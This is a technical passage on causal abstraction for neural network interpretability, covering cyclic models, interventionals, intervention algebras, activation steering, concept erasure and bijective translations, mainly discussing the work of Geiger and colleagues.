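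Geiger and colleagues also describe the example as one that leads to a cyclic model in which any sorted list is a solution. This doesn't fit the model of histories, which keeps the input. It does fit a model that only requires that one more pass changes nothing. For three entries, the mechanisms are:

- X₁ = min(X₁, X₂)
- X₂ = min(max(X₁, X₂), X₃)
- X₃ = max(X₁, X₂, X₃)

The first holds only if X₁ is at most X₂. The second then reduces to X₂ = min(X₂, X₃), which holds only if X₂ is at most X₃, and after that the third holds automatically. The solutions are therefore exactly the sorted lists, such as (1, 2, 3) and (5, 5, 7), and they do not depend on the input. The process has one outcome when run on (3, 1, 2), but the model has infinitely many solutions, so the consistency condition fails. The outcomes and solutions match only if the low-level model also leaves the input unspecified, for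 example by giving each input variable the mechanism X = X, which every value satisfies.

The model leaves out the fact that sorting only rearranges a list. If we add that the entries must be 1, 2 and 3 in some order, only (1, 2, 3) remains. But this requirement constrains all three variables together, and a causal model allows only one mechanism per variable.

### Equilibria that depend on the starting point

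Chemistry has the same difficulty, and there it can't be solved by choosing better mechanisms. Blom, Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *Beyond Structural Causal Models*, study a reaction in which a substrate S binds to an enzyme E and forms a complex C. The complex either falls apart again or releases a product P and the enzyme. New substrate flows in at a constant rate, and product flows out. If all the rate constants are 1, the concentrations stop changing when

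- S = (1 + C) / E
- E = 2C / S
- C = SE / 2
- P = C

The first two equations give SE = 1 + C and SE = 2C. So C = 1, P = 1 and SE = 2, but E can be any positive number. The real system ends up in only one of these states, because the reaction never creates or destroys enzyme. The total amount of free and bound enzyme, T = E + C, stays at its starting value. With T = 2, the system settles at E = 1 and S = 2, and with T = 3, it settles at E = 2 and S = 1.

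Blom and colleagues prove that no causal model with these four variables can capture this behaviour completely. If an experimenter holds E, C and P constant, S settles at (1 + C)/E, whatever the starting amounts were. Any model that predicts this correctly must have a mechanism for S equivalent to the first equation. The same argument applies to the other three variables, so it determines all four mechanisms. Together, these mechanisms have infinitely many solutions. The outcome depends on the starting amounts, but none of the mechanisms refers to them. Adding T as an input doesn't help, because the same argument shows that the mechanisms cannot depend on it.

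Interventions also change which concentrations depend on the starting amounts:

| Intervention | Equilibrium if T = 2 at the start | Equilibrium if T = 3 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | S = 2, E = 1, C = 1 | S = 1, E = 2, C = 1 |
| Fix S at 2 | E = 1, C = 1 | E = 1.5, C = 1.5 |
| Fix E at 1 | S = 2, C = 1 | S = 2, C = 1 |
| Fix C at 2 | none | none |

C doesn't depend on T without an intervention, but it does when S is fixed. Fixing E makes S independent of T. When C is fixed at 2, the first two equations require SE to be both 3 and 4, so there is no solution. Having no solution is correct here, because free enzyme then accumulates without limit and the system never settles.

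Blom and colleagues propose *causal constraints models*, which replace mechanisms with constraints and specify the interventions under which each constraint holds. For example, the constraint that E + C keeps its starting value holds unless someone intervenes on E or C. They prove that these models completely capture the equilibrium behaviour of dynamical systems. The models also suit relations such as the ideal gas law, which hold under every intervention and aren't the mechanism of any single variable. But they don't yet have a graph that researchers can read like that of an ordinary causal model.

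Geiger and colleagues keep one mechanism per variable, so the impossibility result also applies to their models if all interventions on the four concentrations are allowed. Allowing fewer interventions avoids this result. With T as an input and E = T − C as the mechanism of E, the cyclic model has a single solution for every T above 1 and gives the right equilibrium for every intervention on S, E and P. It fails only when an intervention fixes C, because the total amount of enzyme is then no longer constant.

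## Interventionals: interventions that edit mechanisms

In the earlier example, two neurons hold N₁ = a + b and N₂ = a − b, and no pair of constants sets a to 1 and keeps b on every input. We could try using functions instead. Suppose a and b are simply the network's two inputs, A and B. Then we can replace the neurons' mechanisms with

- N₁ = 1 + B
- N₂ = 1 − B

This is a soft intervention, which replaces the mechanisms of chosen variables with functions that don't depend on the old mechanisms. On every input, it sets a to 1 and leaves b unchanged.

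But it only works because we knew how the network computes b and copied that computation into the new mechanisms. In a trained network, b might depend on thousands of earlier activations. The copy also overwrites any earlier change to the same neurons. Suppose we first set b to 5 with the soft intervention N₁ = A + 5 and N₂ = A − 5, and then set a to 1 as above. The second intervention replaces the first, so on the input (0, 3) the neurons hold (4, −2), where b is 3 again, instead of (6, −4).

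We could also try to compute b from the neurons themselves, since b = (N₁ − N₂)/2. The new mechanisms would be N₁ = 1 + (N₁ − N₂)/2 and N₂ = 1 − (N₁ − N₂)/2. Now each neuron is its own parent, and both equations reduce to N₁ + N₂ = 2. This fixes a at 1 but leaves b undetermined. The new mechanisms have to use the values the old mechanisms would have produced, and a soft intervention can't refer to them.

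### The definition

An interventional maps old mechanisms to new ones. Let F_X be the mechanism of X, so that F_X(v) is the value it gives X when the model is in the total setting v. As Geiger and colleagues define it, an interventional on a finite set of variables **X** consists of one map for each variable X in the set:

$$\mathbb{I}_X : \mathsf{Soft}_{\mathbf{X}} \to \mathsf{Soft}_X, \qquad F_X^{\text{new}} = \mathbb{I}_X\langle F_{\mathbf{X}}\rangle.$$

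Soft with a bold **X** is the set of every possible combination of mechanisms for the chosen variables, and Soft with a plain X is the set of possible mechanisms for X alone. So each chosen variable's new mechanism may depend on the old mechanisms of all the chosen variables. The other variables keep their old mechanisms.

The neurons need this freedom. The interventional that sets a to 1 and keeps b is

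$$F_{N_1}^{\text{new}}(v) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F_{N_1}(v) - F_{N_2}(v)\big), \qquad F_{N_2}^{\text{new}}(v) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(F_{N_1}(v) - F_{N_2}(v)\big).$$

If the old mechanisms are A + B and A − B, the interventional replaces them with 1 + B and 1 − B. If b has already been set to 5, the same interventional gives 6 and −4. Its definition does not use A or B, so it also works in a network that computes a and b differently.

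The old mechanisms still depend on the rest of the model. If an experimenter also changes an earlier layer, the interventional preserves the value of b that the neurons would compute from the changed layer, not its value in the original run.

In any single model, an interventional has the same effect as the soft intervention that installs the new mechanisms directly. Geiger and colleagues write that hard and soft interventions cannot isolate quantities spread over overlapping groups of variables. This is true if "set a to 1" has to be one operation that works in different models and after other interventions, but in one model whose mechanisms we already know, a soft intervention can produce the same outcome.

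### Hard and soft interventions as special cases

Geiger and colleagues use a model in which X is a whole number from 0 to 9 and Y is true if X is above 5. Their interventional negates the mechanism of Y:

- Old mechanism: Y is true if X > 5
- Map: F_Y becomes the function that returns "not F_Y(v)"
- New mechanism: Y is true if X ≤ 5

A soft intervention can install the condition X ≤ 5 directly. We can see the difference by applying both operations to a second model, in which Y is true if X is even.

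| Operation on Y | New mechanism if the old one was "X > 5" | New mechanism if the old one was "X is even" |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: fix Y at true | true | true |
| Soft: replace with "X ≤ 5" | X ≤ 5 | X ≤ 5 |
| Interventional: negate | X ≤ 5 | X is odd |

A hard intervention is a soft intervention whose new mechanism is a constant function. A soft intervention is an interventional whose map is constant, so it returns the same new mechanism for every old one. We can treat an intervention on a few variables as an interventional on all variables of the model by mapping the mechanism of each remaining variable to itself. All these operations therefore belong to one set, the interventionals on all variables.

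### The order of composition

Each operation now takes a model and returns a model with the same variables, so doing two in a row is function composition. Geiger and colleagues write i ∘ j for "first i, then j", following Rubenstein and colleagues. This reverses the usual convention, in which f ∘ g applies g first.

The order in which interventionals are applied can change the result. Let y be the hard intervention that fixes Y at true, and let n negate the output of Y's mechanism. In the paper's notation, composition runs from left to right, the reverse of the usual convention. So y ∘ n first fixes Y at true and then negates that constant, which makes Y always false. In n ∘ y, the hard intervention comes last, so Y is always true.

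Soft interventions and interventionals also differ when repeated. Installing "X ≤ 5" twice is the same as installing it once, but negating twice restores the original model. Geiger and colleagues also give an interventional on both variables, which negates the mechanism of Y and makes X equal to 6 if Y is true and 0 otherwise. The original model is acyclic, with X = 0, so it has one solution. Applying the interventional once produces the cyclic model with no solutions discussed earlier, and applying it again produces the one with two. Hard interventions cannot turn an acyclic model into a cyclic one, because they only remove arrows from the graph.

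### Cutting one connection

Researchers who analyse circuits look for a small set of connections that is sufficient for some behaviour of a network. They test a candidate by cutting all the other connections. A hard intervention on a unit is unsuitable for this test because it cuts every connection into the unit.

In the network that computes the absolute difference of X₁ and X₂, we can cut only the connection from X₂ to H₁:

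- Old mechanism: H₁ = ReLU(X₁ − X₂)
- Map: F_H₁ becomes the function that applies F_H₁ to v with X₂ replaced by 0
- New mechanism: H₁ = ReLU(X₁)

The interventional keeps the old mechanism but changes what goes into it. It works the same way on a unit with other weights, turning ReLU(2X₁ + X₂ − 1) into ReLU(2X₁ − 1). On the input (3, 5), the cut has a different effect from either of the nearest hard interventions:

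| Intervention | H₁ | H₂ | O |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Cut the connection from X₂ to H₁ | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Fix X₂ at 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fix H₁ at 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Fixing X₂ also changes H₂, and fixing H₁ stops it from responding to X₁.

We still have to choose a replacement value when we cut the connection, and the result can depend on that choice. If we replace X₂ with 4, perhaps because that is its average over some dataset, H₁ becomes ReLU(3 − 4) = 0 and the output is 2, as if the connection didn't matter on this input. Zeros, averages and values from other inputs are common choices in ablation, the practice of disabling parts of a network to find out what they do.

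Geiger and colleagues describe circuit analysis with a high-level model of three variables: the input, the output and a switch Z. The output is the full network's output when Z is 0, and the behaviour the circuit is supposed to preserve when Z is 1. The interventional that cuts all connections outside the circuit translates to fixing Z at 1. Many edits to the network therefore correspond to one hard intervention on the high-level model.

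Their map τ sets Z to 0 exactly when the affected units have the same values as in an ordinary run. Taken literally, this definition makes the exact condition fail whenever a cut changes nothing. On the input (5, 0), replacing X₂ with 0 leaves H₁ at 5, so τ gives Z = 0 even though the translated intervention fixes Z at 1. This failure comes from how τ detects the cut, so it isn't evidence against the circuit.

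### Erasing a subspace

Concept erasure is a kind of ablation that removes information about one concept from a hidden vector, ideally without affecting anything else. If the concept occupies a linear subspace, we can describe the subspace by a matrix R whose rows are perpendicular vectors of length 1. Multiplying a hidden vector h by R gives its coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying those coordinates by the transpose of R turns them back into a vector. The interventional is

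$$F_H \;\mapsto\; \big(v \mapsto F_H(v) - R^{\top} R\, F_H(v)\big).$$

To erase a from the neurons N₁ and N₂, we use the single row (1, 1)/√2, because a change in a moves both neurons equally:

- Old mechanisms: N₁ = a + b and N₂ = a − b
- Map: subtract half the sum of the two old outputs from each of them
- New mechanisms: N₁ = b and N₂ = −b

With a = 2 and b = 3, the neurons move from (5, −1) to (3, −3).

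Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, don't leave the subspace empty. They fill it with the content it has on a source input s:

$$F_H^{\text{new}}(v) = F_H(v) + R^{\top}\big(R\,h_s - R\,F_H(v)\big),$$

where h_s is the hidden vector in the source run. (They describe R as having perpendicular columns, but the formula needs rows.) If the source has a = −4 and b = 1, its neurons hold (−3, −5). The base neurons (5, −1) then become (−1, −7), which combines a = −4 from the source with b = 3 from the base. In their experiments with GPT-2, the subspaces have 64, 128 or 256 dimensions.

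Filling the subspace tests more than erasing it does. Geiger and colleagues point out that ablation can show whether a network uses a concept but not how, since the matching high-level model has a variable only for whether the concept has been erased, not for its value. Erasure can also miss copies. If a third neuron also holds *a*, later layers can still get *a* from that neuron, and the network may behave as before even though it normally uses N₁ and N₂.

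### Earlier interventions that keep the causes

Researchers in other fields have long needed interventions that change a variable but let it still depend on its causes. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference* (2007), distinguish structural interventions, which make a variable independent of its causes, from parametric ones, which change how it depends on them. Randomising a drug trial is a structural intervention because a coin flip alone decides who gets the drug. Randomly assigning people's incomes would also be structural, but it would be expensive, and assigning someone too little to live on would be unethical. An experimenter could instead make a parametric intervention by adding $10,000 a year to each person's income, which would still depend on education and family background.

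Geiger and colleagues cite parametric interventions as a precedent for mechanisms that depend on earlier ones. Eberhardt and Scheines's examples support this. Adding $10,000 maps F to F + 10,000, and they also suggest inverting the conditional probabilities of a binary variable, which is the probabilistic counterpart of negation. But Eberhardt and Scheines's formal definition replaces the distribution of a variable given its parents with another distribution given the same parents, and the new one needn't depend on the old one. A completely new rule for setting incomes from education and family background would qualify. Cutting a connection would not qualify, since a parametric intervention must leave all the arrows in place. Each intervention also acts on one variable, so the definition has no counterpart to an edit in which N₁'s new mechanism uses N₂'s old one.

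Eberhardt and Scheines also had a different purpose, which was to discover an unknown causal graph with as few experiments as possible. If an experiment can intervene on several variables at once, one experiment with parametric interventions is enough for any number of variables N, while structural interventions need up to log₂(N) + 1 experiments, or four for eight variables. This assumes that there are no hidden common causes, and the parametric experiment needs more data. Reducing the number of experiments matters little for a neural network, because we can derive the graph from the weights. Keeping the neurons' original causes matters because the experimenter wants to preserve the other quantities that the same neurons carry.

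In *A Calculus for Stochastic Interventions*, Correa and Bareinboim (2020) study policies that, instead of setting a variable to a constant, choose its value from other information, possibly at random. One example is treating only patients with high blood pressure. Their σ-calculus is a set of rules for deriving the effects of such policies from observational and experimental data. In *General Transportability of Soft Interventions* (2020), they call these interventions "soft". Except that they can be random, they are also soft interventions in Geiger and colleagues' sense, because the policy replaces the old mechanism.

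Some policies depend on what would have happened without them, such as halving each patient's usual dose. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) presents Correa and Bareinboim's intervention in a form that can handle this. The replacement mechanism can use the same hidden random input as the old one, so it can compute the usual dose and halve it. But as with 1 + B and 1 − B, the modeller has to copy the old rule into the new one. An interventional would map the doctors' rule F to F/2, whatever F was.

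### Every map between models

The definition of an interventional allows any map from mechanisms to mechanisms. An interventional on all variables takes every mechanism of a model and returns a new mechanism for every variable. Once the variables and their possible values are fixed, the mechanisms fully determine the model, so the interventionals on all variables include every function from models to models.

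This set is enormous even with only two binary variables. A mechanism assigns 0 or 1 to each of the four total settings, so there are 16 possible mechanisms per variable and 16 × 16 = 256 models. Counting the intervention that changes nothing, there are 9 hard interventions and 289 soft ones. There are 256²⁵⁶ interventionals, a number with 617 digits. Most of them follow no recognisable rule, and some change different models in unrelated ways. For instance, an interventional can negate the mechanism of Y if the mechanism of X is constant, and do nothing otherwise.

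An interventional can also do work that the experimenter then credits to the network. In the absolute-difference network, consider this one on both hidden units:

$$F_{H_1}^{\text{new}}(v) = F_{H_1}(v) + F_{H_2}(v), \qquad F_{H_2}^{\text{new}}(v) = 0.$$

The output remains correct on every input although H₂ is always 0, because the interventional has moved the computation of H₂ into H₁. On the input (3, 5), the original network gets its whole answer from H₂, and fixing H₂ at 0 without editing H₁ changes the output from 2 to 0. The correct output under the interventional therefore doesn't show that the original network can do without H₂, or what H₁ does by itself.

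Geiger and colleagues call the full set of interventionals "unruly" and, for abstraction, use only sets of interventionals that combine in the same way as hard interventions. This rules out negation, because negating twice restores the original mechanism.

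## When interventionals behave like fixing a variable

Hard interventions follow two rules. Fixing X at 3 and then Y at 7 gives the same model as fixing Y at 7 and then X at 3. Fixing X at 3 and then at 5 gives the same model as fixing it at 5 alone. With x ∘ y again meaning "first x, then y", Geiger and colleagues write the rules as

$$x \circ y = y \circ x \ \text{ (different variables)}, \qquad x \circ y = y \ \text{ (same variable)}.$$

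The rule for different variables is called commutativity, and the rule for the same variable is called left-annihilativity because the later intervention cancels the one on its left. Both rules equate operations, so the two sides must turn every model with the given variables into the same new model.

An intervention algebra is a set of operations that compose in the same way as hard interventions on some set of variables, which don't have to be the variables of the original model. For the neurons N₁ = a + b and N₂ = a − b, the operations "set a and keep b" and "set b and keep a" compose like hard interventions on a and b. Setting a to 1 and b to 5 puts the neurons at 6 and −4 in either order, and a later setting of a overrides an earlier one. So an experimenter can treat a and b as variables to fix, although neither has a neuron of its own.

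Geiger and colleagues point out that assignments in a computer program have the same structure. The order of `x = 3` and `y = 7` doesn't matter, and a later `x = 5` overwrites `x = 3`. Every intervention algebra is the same as an algebra of such assignments, except for the names of its elements.

It follows that repeating an operation from an intervention algebra never changes anything. This gives a quick test, and negation fails it.

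### The representation theorem

The two rules are enough to simplify any sequence of hard interventions. Take this one:

Y = 2, X = 5, Y = 7, Z = 1, X = 3

First we delete every step that a later step overrides, which leaves Y = 7, Z = 1, X = 3. Then we sort the remaining steps by variable in an agreed order, here alphabetical, to get X = 3, Y = 7, Z = 1. Geiger and colleagues call this the normal form. It contains at most one value per variable, so it is a partial setting.

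The representation theorem (Theorem 20) reverses this reasoning. It starts with any collection of basic operations, sorted into classes. For a lamp, the classes might be {dim, bright} and {red, blue}. Two sequences of operations count as equal if we can turn one into the other by swapping adjacent operations from different classes, or by deleting or inserting an operation directly before another from the same class. Under the theorem, the sequences form an intervention algebra when equal sequences are treated as the same element.

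The proof makes each class a variable whose values are the members of the class, so the lamp has a brightness variable and a colour variable. Two sequences are equal exactly when they have the same normal form. Swapping and deleting steps never change the normal form, and they are enough to reach it, since we can move an overridden step right until it is next to the step that overrides it, then delete it. Each normal form is a partial setting of the new variables, and joining two sequences corresponds to carrying out one hard intervention after the other. The lamp has nine normal forms, counting the empty one, just as two binary variables have nine hard interventions.

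The theorem covers sequences whose equalities all follow from the two rules. Actual interventionals can satisfy further equalities, and then the rules are not enough to make them behave like fixing variables. Suppose D erases "dog" from a hidden vector by setting its first coordinate to 0, and A erases "animal" by setting the first two coordinates to 0. From (3, 4, 5), D gives (0, 4, 5) and A gives (0, 0, 5). The two operations commute, and repeating either one changes nothing, so they appear to act on different variables. But D followed by A is the same operation as A alone, and fixing two different variables is never the same as fixing only one.

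Putting D and A into one class doesn't help, because A followed by D would then have to equal D, but it equals A. So these two operations and their combinations don't form an intervention algebra. They do belong to a larger one, which also contains the operation that sets only the second coordinate to 0. Showing that a set of interventionals is an intervention algebra therefore requires checking a third condition, that different normal forms are different operations. Geiger and colleagues' formal definition includes this condition, since it requires an exact match with hard interventions, although they describe the two rules as characterising intervention algebras.

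### Soft interventions and the ordering

Any set of soft interventions that each target a single variable, together with all their compositions, forms an intervention algebra (Theorem 21). A soft intervention ignores the old mechanism, so a later replacement of Y's mechanism cancels an earlier one, and replacements for different variables don't affect each other. The values of the new variables are mechanisms. For example, if the set contains "replace Y's mechanism with X ≤ 5" and "replace Y's mechanism with X is even", the new variable for Y has those two rules as its values.

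The restriction to single variables matters because interventions on several variables can fail to commute without the later one fully cancelling the earlier one. Suppose one intervention fixes X and Y at 0, and another fixes Y and Z at 1. Doing them in this order sets (X, Y, Z) to (0, 1, 1), where X stays at 0 from the first intervention. The reverse order gives (0, 0, 1).

An intervention algebra also has an ordering, which records when one intervention includes another. Geiger and colleagues define

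$$i \le j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad j \circ i = j.$$

In words, i is at most j if doing i after j changes nothing. For example, fixing X at 3 is at most fixing X at 3 and Y at 7, because after the second intervention X is already 3. The order of composition matters. If the condition were i ∘ j = j, with i done first, then fixing X at 5 would also count as at most fixing X at 3 and Y at 7, because the later intervention overwrites the 5.

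Rubenstein and colleagues' map ω has to preserve this ordering on hard interventions. The 2025 definition of exact transformation extends that requirement to interventionals, so it accepts only interventionals that come from an intervention algebra. For other interventionals, the relation may not be an ordering. Negation, for example, is not less than or equal to itself, because negating a second time changes the result.

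### Setting a single digit

Geiger and colleagues illustrate interventionals that form an algebra with the decimal digits of an integer. To set the digit at position p (counting from 0 on the right) to q, the new mechanism computes the old output, subtracts the old digit times 10ᵖ and adds q times 10ᵖ. If the old mechanism gives 472, setting the tens digit to 9 gives 472 − 70 + 90 = 492, and then setting the ones digit to 5 gives 495. Setting the ones digit first gives 475, and then setting the tens digit also gives 495. Setting the tens digit to 9 and then to 1 gives 412, the same as setting it to 1 directly.

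As with setting a and keeping b, no hard intervention can do this, because the other digits still come from the old mechanism. But the digit operations compose exactly like hard interventions on separate variables, one for each digit, with values from 0 to 9.

The example requires every combination of digits to be a possible value. If a variable only takes values from 0 to 365, such as a day of the year, setting the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397, which isn't a possible value. For negative integers, the formula works if division rounds down, as it does in Python. If division rounds towards zero, setting the tens digit of −37 to 5 gives 43, and doing it again gives 53.

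### Adding a steering vector

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to one of a network's hidden vectors to push the network's output in some direction, such as a more formal tone. Adding (2, 2) to N₁ and N₂ raises a by 2 and leaves b unchanged. With a = 2 and b = 3, the neurons go from (5, −1) to (7, 1), where a is 4. Adding the vector again gives (9, 3), where a is 6. The second addition doesn't override the first, so no intervention algebra can contain this operation.

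This creates a problem for Geiger and colleagues' account of steering. They write that their framework can represent steering if we define ω on steering interventions. But their definition of exact transformation requires an intervention algebra, and they don't discuss what happens when someone adds the same steering vector twice.

We could set a to 4 instead of adding the vector, and repeating the operation would then change nothing. But this is a different intervention, because on an input with a = −1, adding the vector gives a = 1, while setting gives a = 4. We could also add a variable S to the model, with default value 0, and let the hidden vector be its old value plus S. Steering then fixes S at the chosen vector, and fixing it there again has no effect. This satisfies the definition, but only by using a variable that the experimenter has added to the network.

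Additions commute whatever the angle between the vectors, but their effects can still interfere. *ORBIT* (2026), which proposes a method for steering several attributes at once, reports the angles between steering directions for different tones. At one layer, "casual" and "empathetic" have a cosine of 0.46, and "concise" and "expert" have a cosine of −0.45. If the direction vectors have length 1, adding 10 units of "casual" also adds 4.6 units in the direction of "empathetic". Adding both "casual" and "empathetic" therefore steers too strongly, while adding both "concise" and "expert" partly cancels out.

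*Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) treats commutativity as a matter of degree for interventions on whole language models. It proposes applying two interventions in both orders and measuring how much the order affects performance. This is a weaker requirement than commutativity, since the two orders can produce different networks with the same score.

### Erasing directions that overlap

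Erasing a direction passes the test that steering fails, because the component is already 0 the second time. But two erasures may not commute. Take the hidden vector (3, 4) and the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, which are 45° apart. An orthogonal projection removes a direction w of length 1 by subtracting (w · h)w from the vector h:

| Order | Start | After one erasure | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
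| (1, 0), then (1, 1)/√2 | (3, 4) | (0, 4) | (−2, 2) |
| (1, 1)/√2, then (1, 0) | (3, 4) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |

In the top row, the vector ends up with a component of −2 along (1, 0), although we had already erased that direction. Removing a component of size s along w changes the component along another direction u by −s times the cosine of the angle between u and w. Here s is 4/√2 and the cosine is 1/√2, so the change is −2. Erasures of two different directions commute only if the directions are perpendicular.

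Directions that are not perpendicular can also form an intervention algebra. We can write any vector in the plane as p(1, 0) + q(1, 1)/√2, and for (3, 4) this gives p = −1 and q = 4√2. Setting p to 0 gives (4, 4), setting q to 0 gives (−1, 0), and setting both to 0 gives (0, 0) in either order. In these coordinates, setting p and setting q satisfy both rules for all values.

But this changes the operations. Erasing (1, 0) by projection turned (3, 4) into (0, 4), while setting p to 0 turns it into (4, 4). The value of p, here the first coordinate minus the second, depends on which other direction we chose. So when we say to remove a direction, we also have to say what should stay fixed.

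We can't use oblique coordinates when there are more directions than dimensions. Three directions in a plane can't be three separate variables, because the components along two of them determine the third. They also can't all be perpendicular, because the average squared cosine between them is at least 0.25, with equality when they are 60° apart.

Language models may well be in this position, since many researchers think these models represent more features than they have dimensions. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, try to make the overlap as small as possible. They use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a hidden vector as a combination of a few directions chosen from 65,536. In their theoretical model, changing one feature by δ changes the reading of another by δ times the cosine between their directions. The upper bound they prove on the resulting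 output error grows with the squares of these cosines.

Miller and colleagues then trained the autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping directions, inserted it into the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and adapted the model around it. Accuracy on grade-school maths problems did not change significantly. In one example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", and the model wrote about Aquaman instead and still reached the right answer. They report that the penalty makes interventions more isolated. However, they changed the network, so the result doesn't show that the original model's features were separable. The theorem guarantees that small overlaps do little harm in their theoretical model, but it gives only an upper bound, so large overlaps might do little harm too.

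### Modular features

Geiger and colleagues propose that a set of variables counts as parts of a network, or modular features, if the variables form an intervention algebra and we can reach them by a bijective translation. This is an invertible map that rewrites the model's total settings in new variables. For neurons N₁ and N₂, the map computes a = (N₁ + N₂)/2 and b = (N₁ − N₂)/2. To set a, we translate the neurons' values into a and b, replace a, and translate back.

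The digit example illustrates both parts of the definition. For integers from 0 to 999, the three digits are modular features, because every integer corresponds to exactly one combination of digits. For all integers, the digit operations still form an algebra, but the map is no longer invertible, because there are infinitely many digit variables and setting them all to 1 corresponds to no integer.

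The definition is deliberately broad. Many researchers assume that networks represent concepts as directions, but Geiger and colleagues worry that this assumption could rule out meaningful structure. They cite small recurrent networks whose features are not linearly accessible. If the assumption is correct, they add, rotations should suffice as translations. The oblique example shows that the directions must also be perpendicular. Both p and q are linear, but no rotation can turn them into two separate coordinates, because a rotation keeps the axes at right angles.

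### Separate control without use or meaning

Once we have a bijective translation, the algebra comes for free. Geiger and colleagues show that the hard interventions on the new variables always correspond to interventionals on the old ones that compose in the same way. So a and b are modular features, but so are N₁ and N₂ themselves, although each of them mixes a and b. So are these two:

$$u = N_1, \qquad w = N_2 + N_1^3.$$

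If the neurons hold (2, 5), then u is 2 and w is 13. Setting u to 1 and keeping w changes the neurons to (1, 12), and setting u back to 2 returns them to (2, 5). These operations follow both rules, even though we would not expect w to represent anything.

Which features are modular doesn't depend on the network's weights. The rules compare operations on all models with the same variables, so a trained network and an untrained one of the same size have exactly the same modular features. The algebra therefore can't be used to find what a network has learned.

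The algebra also doesn't show that the network uses a feature. Suppose the next layer computes O = N₁ + N₂, which equals 2a. We can set b to any value without changing a, but the output stays the same. To find out whether the network uses b, we have to look at the intervention's downstream effects.

Setting a neuron's value can change the output even if the neuron plays no role in how the network normally gets its answers. Suppose a neuron H is 0 on every input and the output is X + H. Setting H to 5 changes the output, so H can be used to control it. An interchange intervention would reveal that H normally plays no role, because it would only replace 0 with 0 and leave the output unchanged. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about steering, which can push a network into states that no input produces. They conclude that an analysis without interchange interventions may show how to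 control a network's reasoning but not how the network reasons.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a way to narrow this gap. Its experiments start from a shuffled prompt and use the matching correct prompt for comparison. One intervention adds the steering vector at its usual strength, another first rescales the vector to the size of the natural difference between the two prompts' activations, and a third copies in the activation from the correct prompt. If a vector worked only when it was much larger than the natural difference, its success would be weak evidence about what the network ordinarily does with that direction.

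A feature's effects can also add to those of other features even when the feature does not correspond to one concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) reports that steering two concepts at once has almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. But steering a feature for one concept could also affect other concepts, and this additivity suggests that interactions between features do not cause those side effects.

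Features must get their meaning from outside the algebra. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), it comes from ground-truth factors that determine the network's input, and each human concept corresponds to a whole block of learned features, which an experimenter sets together. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) instead restricts the translations. It holds that a system implements a computation only relative to a suitable class of translations, which someone has to specify and defend. The definition of modular features has no such restriction, so u and w satisfy it as well as a and b do.

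## Bijective translation

The invertible map from the neurons N₁ and N₂ to the quantities a and b can also be used to rewrite the whole model, so that a and b become variables with their own mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues call the result a bijective translation of the original model.

### How to translate a model

Let τ be an invertible map from the total settings of the old model to those of the new one. Write F(v) for the total setting we get by applying every mechanism of the old model to v at once. The mechanism of a new variable X* is then

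$$F_{X^*}(v^*) = \mathrm{Proj}_{X^*}\Big(\tau\big(F(\tau^{-1}(v^*))\big)\Big),$$

where Proj picks out the value of X*. In words, we translate the new setting back, apply all the old mechanisms, translate the result forward, and look up X*.

Take a network with inputs A and B, neurons N₁ = A + B and N₂ = A − B, and output O = N₁ + N₂. The translation leaves A, B and O alone and replaces the neurons with a = (N₁ + N₂)/2 and b = (N₁ − N₂)/2. The three steps are:

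- Translate back: N₁ = a + b and N₂ = a − b
- Apply the mechanisms: N₁ becomes A + B, N₂ becomes A − B, and O becomes (a + b) + (a − b) = 2a
- Translate forward: a becomes A, b becomes B, and O is still 2a

So the new model has the mechanisms a = A, b = B and O = 2a. Both neurons were parents of the output in the old model, but b has no children in the new one, so the graph now shows that the network never uses b.

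A total setting v is a solution of the old model exactly when F(v) = v, and then τ(v) is a solution of the new model. The two models therefore have the same number of solutions, which may be zero, one or infinitely many.

A bijective translation can change the number of variables, as when an integer becomes three digits or two neurons become one variable whose values are pairs. If the number of total settings is finite, it must be the same in both models. For example, a variable with 366 values can split into three variables with 2, 3 and 61 values.

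Each hard intervention on the new model corresponds to an interventional on the old one. If i* fixes the new variables I*, and V* is the set of all new variables, the interventional is

$$\mathbb{I}\langle F\rangle(v) = \tau^{-1}\Big(\mathrm{Proj}_{V^*\setminus I^*}\big(\tau(F(v))\big)\,\cup\, i^*\Big).$$

It computes what the old mechanisms would have produced, translates the result into the new variables, overwrites the ones in I*, and translates back. Fixing a at 1 gives the formulas for N₁ and N₂ that we built by hand earlier.

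### Why a translation is always exact

Theorem 30 states that every bijective translation is an exact transformation relative to the interventionals just defined, so we can intervene and translate in either order and get the same result.

In the proof, w[i*] is the total setting w with the variables in I* overwritten by the values in i*. The map F* applies all the new mechanisms at once, so F*(v*) = τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*))).

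1. A total setting v solves the old model after the interventional exactly when v = τ⁻¹(τ(F(v))[i*]).
2. Applying τ to both sides gives τ(v) = τ(F(v))[i*].
3. By the definition of F*, τ(F(v)) is the same as F*(τ(v)), so τ(v) = F*(τ(v))[i*].
4. This is the condition for τ(v) to solve the new model after the hard intervention i*.

Since τ is invertible, we can also run the steps in reverse, so each solution on one side corresponds to exactly one solution on the other.

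The map ω between interventions must also preserve their ordering, and it does because the interventionals compose like the hard interventions they correspond to. When one interventional follows another, the τ⁻¹ at the end of the first cancels the τ at the start of the second, which leaves two overwriting steps in a row.

The proof makes no assumptions about the mechanisms, so it also works for cyclic models and for models without solutions. Like the algebra, the theorem therefore can't show what a particular network has learned.

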